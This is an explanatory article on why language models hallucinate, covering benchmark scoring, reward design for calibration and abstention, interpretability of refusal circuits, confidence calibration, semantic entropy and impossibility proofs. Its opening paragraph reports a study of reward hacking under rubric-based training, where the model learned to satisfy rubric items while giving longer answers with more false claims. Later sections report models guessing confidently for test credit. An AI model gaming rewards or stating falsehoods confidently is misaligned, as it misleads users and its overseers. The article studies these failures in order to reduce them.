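Some developers and researchers now grade long answers with rubrics, lists of points that a good answer should cover or avoid. Rubrics can also miss errors. For *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted clinically meaningful errors into medical answers and compared the scores before and after. On all three sets of questions, the most common result was no change in the score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, among 12,956 rubric items for 500 prompts, items that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that require something to be absent carried 8.6%. During training, the share of items the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second. Its answers also became longer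 and contained more incorrect claims, though this correlation doesn't prove that the rubrics were responsible.

### Two OpenAI models on the same questions

SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions, with each response graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and doesn't attempt those where it is not confident of the answer. But companies often report only the share of correct answers.

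Kalai and colleagues use SimpleQA to compare two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. The first two rows below are OpenAI's published figures. The others come from a later rerun for the *Nature* paper, in which the researchers also tried telling the models to always make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and condition | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
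|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, published | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, published | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, rerun | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy in both the published figures and the ordinary rerun, but it makes roughly three or more times as many false statements. Subtracting one point for each false statement reverses the order. On the published figures, o4-mini would then average −0.51 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.04.

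The last two rows suggest that GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini in the ordinary test because it abstained more readily, not because it lacked knowledge. When told to guess, it answered nearly all the questions it had previously declined. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its errors by 55.9, so only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, but that was enough to raise its accuracy above o4-mini's.

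### The four-model experiment

The *Nature* paper also tests whether a company that judged its models by accuracy would want to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put all the SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used default settings and didn't try to make the comparison between companies fair.

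The method was a consistency check. A model answered the question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer; otherwise it replied "I don't know".

The researchers tried this both with the scoring rule hidden, as in an ordinary test, and with the rule stated in the prompt. Each cell in the table shows the model's average score without the check, followed by its average score with the check.

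| Model | Rule hidden, L = 0 | Rule hidden, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the rule hidden and no penalty for wrong answers, the score is plain accuracy, and the check lowered it for every model. But the check also reduced the share of wrong answers, which is the accuracy minus the L = 1 score. That share fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A company that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it prevented at least a third of each model's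 wrong answers.

With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Abstaining is pointless at L = 0, so the researchers used a different check there, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column show that a second attempt helps accuracy a little, but they aren't evidence that an abstention method can win on an accuracy test.

The researchers also stated penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at these penalties, so a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have beaten them. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often for the stated penalties.

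When a test states its scoring rule, one model can do well at every penalty by guessing when errors carry no penalty and declining to answer when the penalty is high. If the rule is hidden, a model that is always cautious or always guesses will do badly on some tests. A hidden rule is still useful for measuring how a product behaves for ordinary users, who, as Kalai and colleagues concede, rarely state a confidence threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) takes this approach with products that answer from retrieved documents, applying an undisclosed penalty of 4, and so a threshold of 80%.

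### How training itself can favour confident answers

Test scores influence which model a company releases, but the rewards used in post-training change the model directly. In preference training, the reward often comes from a second model that developers train to predict which answers people prefer. Suppose a user asks for someone's birthday, and one answer is "September 30" while the other is "sometime in autumn". A rater who can't check the date may well prefer the more specific answer. If enough raters do so, the assistant will learn to give exact dates even when it has no basis for them.

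OpenAI's 2023 plots of GPT-4's loss of calibration were an early sign that reinforcement learning can disturb a model's confidence. But the plots cover one old model on multiple-choice questions, and they can't separate the effect of human preferences from that of other rewards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites other studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning.

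Preference training doesn't always increase false statements, and it can correct common misconceptions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other methods on four sets of factual questions. For two small models, average hallucination rates rose slightly when the models answered from memory (from 53.1% to 57.8% for Llama 3.1 8B) and fell slightly when they had retrieved documents (from 54.1% to 49.6%).

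Training on examples of correct answers had a much larger effect in the same study. When Llama answered from memory, this training raised its hallucination rate from 53.1% to 75.2% and lowered its accuracy from 32.1% to 24.8%. Llama also stopped abstaining altogether. Wei and colleagues think this happened because many examples contain facts the model doesn't know. The model can't learn all those facts from a few examples, but it learns that every question gets a definite answer.

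### Rewarding honest confidence

Models that write out their reasoning usually learn to do so through rewards for correct final answers. As Damani and colleagues note, almost all successful training of this kind uses a binary reward, which brings the exam incentive into training itself. They tried a different reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

R = c − (q − c)²

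where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, which gives a reward of p². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence but only 0.20 if it states 100%. Since p² grows with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every measure of calibration preserves this incentive to choose the likeliest answer. A logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so an unsure model could do better by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

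Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. The calibration gap below is the average difference between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

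| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration gap, same task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration gap, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly closed the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy on the training task, while lowering accuracy there by about one percentage point. On unfamiliar tests the gap was still 0.21, too large for users to rely on the stated percentages. The binary reward widened the gap on those tests but narrowed it on the training task, because the model answered correctly more often there.

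A model trained this way still answers every question, and good calibration doesn't make its answers right, so the developer or the user has to decide which to disregard.

### Rewarding abstention

Wei and colleagues included abstention in the training reward, giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which corresponds to L = 1 and a threshold of 50%. The training method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one sample is an abstention and the rest are errors, a binary reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward gives the abstention a higher score than the errors, so training reinforces it. If one of the samples is correct, it scores higher than the abstention, so the model doesn't learn to abstain on questions it can answer.

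They trained the same models by the same method with each reward. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B across four sets of questions, without retrieved documents:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones. The three-way reward cut errors by about two thirds compared with the binary reward, but lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. For the other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the three-way reward cut errors from 70.6% to 12.9%, but accuracy fell from 28.6% to 18.6%, a loss of about a third of the correct answers.

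Developers can adjust this trade-off. On one set of questions, with documents supplied, Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of −0.5, Llama gave wrong answers to 26.9% of questions and abstained on 15.4%. With +0.5, it gave wrong answers to 15.8% and abstained on 33.7%. In theory, this change raises the confidence above which answering scores better than abstaining from 25% to 75%, so the model was expected to abstain more often, as it did.

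Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without any retraining. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0.4 and an error would lose 1. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%. They also asked for a confidence score and added five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The share of questions about little-known subjects that GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and the error rate among its answers fell from 53% to 36%.

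Wrong answers fell from about 52% to 20% of all questions, and correct answers fell from about 45% to 36%. Zong and colleagues then made the model answer the questions it had declined, and found that it had withheld about a fifth of the answers it would have got right. Simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain had less predictable results. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and a small Llama model answered almost none.

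### Is the argument new, and is it proven?

The reasoning about when to guess is not new. Engineers have studied selective prediction, in which a system declines the cases it is likely to get wrong, since at least 1970, and examiners have deducted marks for wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues write of such penalties that "this idea is not new", but they argue that researchers have mostly put them into separate hallucination tests, which have little influence when the main tests all reward guessing. They recommend adding penalties to the main tests and stating the penalty in each question, which they acknowledge an earlier study did.

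A more serious objection is that nobody has measured how much hallucination in commercial products results from pressure to score well. Kalai and colleagues assert that companies in effect optimise test scores throughout development, when they choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible, but they offer no record of a company rejecting a more cautious model because its accuracy was lower. Their experiment shows what selecting for accuracy would favour, but not what developers chose. OpenAI also writes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

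OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is evidence that the pressure has limits, because the model's SimpleQA accuracy was below o4-mini's. The *Nature* paper itself says that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, and they fell while most popular tests still used binary grading.

The training experiments provide the best causal evidence. The *TruthRL* comparison changed only the reward, and one resulting model never abstained while another abstained on nearly half the questions. This shows that binary rewards can cause guessing in small models. It is still unknown how much of the guessing in a large commercial assistant comes from such rewards, and how much comes from preference training, examples or the base model.

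### What developers share and what they can choose

The incentive is common to the whole industry. Google and OpenAI have published results on many of the tests in the survey, and binary rewards are standard when training models to reason. A company that makes its model more cautious therefore risks looking worse than its rivals on the same public tests.

But companies can avoid this cause much more easily than the one in pretraining, because each sets its own rewards and can decide how much weight to give a public score. The published scores from the *Nature* experiment imply that, with no scoring rule stated and no consistency check, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro only about 1%. Anthropic's report on its later Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a wrong answer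 below no answer.

Neither policy specifies how sure a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. A threshold of 50% might be reasonable for the first and too low for the second, so a developer who sets a single default for all users will get one of these cases wrong.

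## Can a model tell when it does not know?

A model can follow a confidence threshold only if something indicates how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers look for signs of this in the network's internal activity, in the confidence the model states, and in how much its answers vary when they repeat the question. All three carry some information, but they can disagree. Internal activity may indicate that a question has no answer while the reply sounds certain, and a model may give the same wrong answer every time. Inspecting internal activity requires access to the model's weights, so most users can judge only from the model's words.

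### A familiar name can switch off a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated part of the network with 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced how the features influenced one another, then tested the results by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

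One of their examples uses an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When the researchers gave the model the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". A base model would behave this way, since the name of a sport is the most likely continuation. When they asked the same thing as a user's question, the model apologised and said it had no definite record of a sports figure with that name.

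The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features. These seem to be active by default in text formatted as a conversation with the assistant, and an unfamiliar name makes them more active. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that respond to well-known people and topics suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers. When the researchers activated the known-person features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified".

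The same failure can occur without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers, it declined. In the Karpathy case, several known-person features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account for general readers, describes this as a misfire in which the model recognises the name, the default refusal switches off, and the model invents a plausible answer.

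A model can recognise a name without having learned the fact that the user asked for. A person's name may appear thousands of times in the training text and their birthday only once. If this circuit is typical, obscure questions about fairly well-known people should be particularly risky, because the name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal.

The evidence for the circuit is good but narrow, because it comes from a few chosen examples in one model. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They had to change the features a lot to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

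### A late signal to abstain

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a similar competition in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families: Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Mistral's Ministral and Microsoft's Phi. They used three collections of questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definite answer, some come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and some require several documents, one of which is missing.

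Just before a model writes the first word of its reply, it gives every token a score called a logit. Nguyen and colleagues separated the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure", from all the others. They then defined a margin:

Δ = (highest score of an answering token) − (highest score of an abstaining token)

A positive margin favours answering. On one unanswerable question, a small Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, so the likeliest opening of an answer was about 26 times as probable as the likeliest opening of an abstention (e^3.25 ≈ 26). In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

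The margin helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When one of each was picked at random, the answerable question had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. (This measure, called AUROC, is also common in tests of hallucination detectors.) But the margin was often on the wrong side of zero. On average, it favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen to 41% for the smallest Gemma. It also favoured abstaining on about 32% of the answerable questions, so making the models more cautious across the board would have lost many good answers.

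To find which parts of the network produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while adding pressure either to open every gate or to close every gate. They counted a component as important if its gate resisted that pressure, as typically about 5% did.

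The components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that promote abstaining. At 60–70% of the way through the layers, every model had more than twice as many answering components as abstaining ones, and the numbers were nearly equal only towards the end. Whether the model eventually abstained or wrongly answered, the margin in favor of answering grew until about 80% of the way through. It then fell sharply when the model abstained. When the model wrongly answered, the margin kept rising for longer, and the later correction was too weak to reverse it.

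Strengthening the abstaining components by up to three times cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small separate classifier trained on the activity of these components worked better. It judged correctly whether to answer in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the models' own margins, and cut the share of answerable questions declined to 12.7%. The models therefore had usable information about whether a question was answerable that their replies did not reflect.

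Kalai and colleagues infer a shared cause of hallucination from how companies train and test their models. Nguyen and colleagues find that models from five companies also fail in a similar way internally, with a correction that comes late and is weak. This is roughly what one would expect if post-training taught a network to abstain after it had already learned to continue any text. Their study can't confirm this explanation, because it included no base models and its ten models share a network design as well as a training method.

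The models were also small, open and much weaker than the leading commercial assistants, although the classifier gave similar gains on two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. An unanswerable question is not quite the same as one whose answer the model hasn't learned, and the study doesn't cover wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as a stranger's birthday.

It is also unclear how these results fit with Anthropic's. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the refusal is on by default and a familiar name suppresses it, whereas in these ten models the push to answer comes first. The models may work differently, or the two methods may have detected different parts of a similar process.

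### Wrong answers despite the right facts

The errors discussed so far occur when a model lacks a fact and answers anyway. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies wrong answers from models that have the relevant facts. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, except for one detail that rules one of them out. In an example from the paper, the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the description says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because it associates him so strongly with relativity that the "not" has little effect.

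For each question, the researchers also asked separately about the decisive detail, once for each scientist. The models had no web search. These are the results with the higher setting for reasoning:

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when both facts were right | Wrong when at least one fact was wrong | Share of errors made with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36% |
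| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.3% | 6.2% | 37.2% | 53% |

Missing knowledge still matters a lot. A model was roughly 5 to 11 times as likely to make an error when it had got at least one of the separate facts wrong. But between a third and four fifths of the errors occurred when it had both right. Gemini's share is so high partly because it knew both facts for nearly 98% of the questions, so few of its errors could come from missing knowledge. With less reasoning, Claude's error rate rose to 23.9% and DeepSeek's to 37.2%, and over half of those errors also occurred when the model had both facts right.

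The models seem to have trouble recalling the right fact when two candidates compete. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and setting produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. Fame alone doesn't explain the mistakes, since every model made fewer when the wrong candidate was more famous. Hu and colleagues suspect more specific associations, such as between a person and an award or an institution, but they can't check this directly because the training data is secret.

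They also wrote 500 everyday questions like one that many models get wrong: whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Unlike the scientist errors, these are reasoning errors more than hallucinations, because a reader can tell from the question that the car has to be at the car wash.

Missing knowledge therefore doesn't explain every hallucination, and a perfect internal record of which facts a model has learned would not prevent them all. Kim and colleagues' "semantic illusions" also support this, because the model gives the right answer when the question is worded differently. This evidence doesn't show how common such errors are in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues chose pairs of scientists for their similarity and required a choice between two names, and they say that their results don't cover open-ended fabrications.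 Gemini helped write the scientist questions, so comparing its low error rate with those of the other models may not be fair.

### How accurate is stated confidence?

Users can ask a model how sure it is, but the reply is generated text and may not match the model's internal probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in its stated confidence, or the reverse. They checked the published reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none included calibration results. Most of the evidence on calibration comes from outside researchers.

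The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports figures for two 2026 models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The models answered each of 41 questions three times by searching a folder of invented financial documents and irrelevant files.

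| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0–59 | 6 | 42.5% | 16.7% | 25.8 |
| Fable 5 | 60–79 | 5 | 72.0% | 100% | 28.0 |
| Fable 5 | 80–89 | 26 | 85.4% | 65.4% | 20.0 |
| Fable 5 | 90–100 | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 60–79 | 2 | 75.0% | 0% | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 80–89 | 3 | 86.0% | 33.3% | 52.7 |
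| GPT-5.6-sol | 90–100 | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 17.0 |

For Fable 5 the calculation is

(6 × 25.8 + 5 × 28.0 + 26 × 20.0 + 81 × 4.6) / 118 ≈ 10.1 points

and the same sum for GPT-5.6-sol gives 18.8. The two models were about equally accurate on these answers, at 81% and 79%, but their stated confidence was not equally useful. Suppose a user had accepted only answers with a confidence of 90 or more. With Fable 5, this rule would have filtered out 14 of the 23 wrong answers, at the cost of 23 right ones. With GPT-5.6-sol it would have filtered out only 4 of the 26 wrong answers, because the model gave nearly all its answers a confidence above 90.

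Some groups are tiny. The 75-point gap, for instance, rests on two answers. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, which made the models look more overconfident than they were. Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%, which is still high.

Other tests are more favourable to the best models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 2025 and 2026 and asked for a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of about 7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 9. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had an error of 5 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, had an error of 34 points and was right only 55% of the time.

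The researchers ranked the models by Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence gets an average score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that, even though all five were right more than half the time. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always score better than older ones.

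A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as what colour a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. The better models usually stated a confidence of about 25% on these, which is the right figure for a pure guess. They can therefore at least recognise some questions they have no way of answering.

Results look much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro answers 46% correctly with a calibration error of 51 points. The leaderboard's error measure gives more weight to large gaps, but that can't account for the whole difference from 9 points. The choice of questions probably matters more. The organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, which favours questions with a tempting wrong answer. The most accurate model on the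 leaderboard in late 2026 scores 55% with a calibration error of 39 points, while the next scores 47% with an error of only 20. The first models tested typically had errors above 80 points, so calibration has clearly improved.

Newer models also did better at judging their own work on mathematical proofs. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had calibration errors of 12 or 13 points when filling gaps in proofs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini had errors above 40.

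The wording of the request also affects calibration. When Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini for its confidence, adding stated payoffs and principles to the prompt reduced its calibration error on questions about little-known subjects from 17 to 10 points.

Given this variation, reading "90% sure" as a literal 90% seems unwise without evidence about that model on that kind of question. A figure lower than the model usually gives is more informative, if its figures vary at all. A single figure for a long answer is less useful, because it doesn't show which sentence is doubtful. While Sánchez was preparing the paper, Fable 5 gave accurate tables of the results and three false claims about the study, with no obvious difference in tone.

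### Asking the same question several times

When a model is guessing, its answers often differ from one attempt to the next, as they did when one chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured this variation as semantic entropy, which is low when a model's answers agree in meaning and high when they conflict.

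Suppose we ask a model "Where did Adam Kalai get his doctorate?" five times, and it answers "Carnegie Mellon", "CMU", "At Carnegie Mellon University", "MIT" and "Harvard". The calculation has three steps.

1. A second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The first three answers form one group, and "MIT" and "Harvard" each form a group of their own.
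2. Each group's share of the answers serves as its probability. Here the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.
3. The entropy is the negative sum of each share multiplied by its logarithm:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, and five with different meanings would give ln 5, or about 1.61. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.59 here. Without grouping by meaning, the example would give the maximum of 1.61, because no two answers have the same wording.

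Researchers can check long answers one claim at a time. The detector in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sorts 25 answers to the same prompt by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

Two findings give good reason to expect the method to work on short factual questions. Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers was well calibrated in base models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of language models in medicine, reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than measures based on token probabilities, on both short questions and longer texts.

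Later tests on other kinds of question found the entropy measure much weaker. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, its average AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions was about 0.53, barely better than chance. It wasn't quite designed for that task, since a model that replies "I don't know" five times has an entropy of zero, just like a model that gives the right answer five times. But it also scored 0.53 at detecting a small Llama model's wrong answers to Hu and colleagues' scientist questions. Hu and colleagues explain that these errors are often confident, so the answers don't vary much.

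This limit follows from the formula. If all five answers had been "MIT", they would form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy would be zero even though every answer was wrong. Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal that a model is guessing at random, but not that a consistent answer is false. Farquhar and colleagues say their method detects only arbitrary hallucinations, which they call "confabulations". Kim and colleagues use that word differently. A model is likely to repeat an error when its training text contains a popular misconception, or when a strong association points to the wrong person.

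The experiment in *Nature* shows roughly how common repeated errors are. Four commercial models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed this check, as did about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. More attempts would catch some of the remaining errors, at a higher cost, but not those that a model makes every time.

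The evidence for detecting those errors has to come from outside the model. When Hu and colleagues gave a checking program the full profiles of both scientists, it detected the wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.99. Methods that used only the model's own activity or repeated answers scored between 0.53 and 0.66.

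## Has it been proved that hallucination can never be eliminated?

Several papers contain proofs that hallucination is inevitable, but Kalai and colleagues deny this. Both sides can be right, because they define hallucination differently and require different things of a model. A program that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, so the theorems apply to systems that must also do something else, such as answer every question or be able to produce every true statement.

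### A question that each model gets wrong

The best-known argument is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which describes a "formal world" where every question has exactly one correct output, given by a function f that a computer program could calculate. A model hallucinates in this world if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one question. A wrong output counts as a hallucination even if it is not plausible or confident.

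The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Put the models in rows and the questions in columns, and suppose that all the answers are numbers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Model B | 4 | **9** | 2 |
| Model C | 5 | 7 | **1** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 10 | 2 |

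Each correct answer is the number on the diagonal plus 1, so model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The same method works for an infinite list of models. Further training doesn't help, because each stage of a model's training has its own row. If the correct answer to question n instead differs from the answers of the first n models, every model makes infinitely many errors. Model A is then wrong on every question, and model B on every question from the second onwards.

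This argument applies to any set of models that a program could list. For a single model of any design, the list needs to include only that model at each stage of its training. Xu and colleagues add that no model can remove all its errors by checking its own answers, because the model and its checks together form another model to which the same argument applies.

The weak point is that the proof starts with the models and then constructs a truth that contradicts them, rather than starting with the facts of our world and showing that every model gets one of them wrong. If a program can calculate f, that program is itself a model with no errors in the world of f. But no single training method can succeed for every possible f. Xu and colleagues apply their conclusion to real models on the grounds that the formal world is part of the real one, but this step is much less secure than the proof.

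They also name some real tasks that current models can't complete, such as listing every string of n characters in a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100 there are more than 10³⁰ strings, far too many for any existing model to write out. Few people would call an unfinished list a hallucination, though, and a model could reply that the list is too long.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Nobody invented this question to defeat a particular model. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Suppose a model always replies "yes" or "no" and is wrong about only finitely many programs. Adding a table of the right answers for those programs would make it correct in every case, which Turing proved impossible. A model that always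 replies "yes" or "no" must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

But this model isn't allowed to say "I don't know". Mohsin and colleagues also conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which doesn't follow from an infinite number of errors. (They base that remark on a separate theorem, whose printed proof contains a slip: a rule meant to return to each model again and again selects each one only once. Xu and colleagues' proof of the same theorem doesn't have this problem.)

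### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong about infinitely many others. But those others make up only 1/2²⁰ of what people ask, so users would see a wrong answer about once in a million questions.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use this distinction to reply to Xu and colleagues. They accept the impossibility result and strengthen it by constructing a single set of correct answers that no program could calculate and on which every computable model fails infinitely often. They then measure hallucination by the probability that a model's reply to a randomly drawn question is unacceptable. Whatever the acceptable answers are, and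 however often people ask each question, some training method can bring this probability as close to zero as desired.

The proof assumes that the training questions come from the same source as the users' questions, that every training answer is acceptable, and that there are enough examples. The program learns by rote, storing each question with its answer and returning a blank for any question it hasn't seen. With enough examples, unseen questions become so rare that they hardly matter.

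The amount of training data needed can be absurdly large, because it grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. They don't think real models need so much data, since real language has patterns that their proof deliberately ignores. They aim to show that diagonal arguments can't explain the errors people actually see, and that these errors must come from the data or the algorithms. The theorem shows this, but it doesn't give developers a practical way to reduce errors.

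It also doesn't conflict with the singleton bound. That bound concerns the facts missing from a finite collection, whereas Suzuki and colleagues let the collection grow until it covers almost everything people ask about. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that this treats the training data as representative of the future. Training data can't be representative when the questions are about new events.

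### What "I don't know" changes

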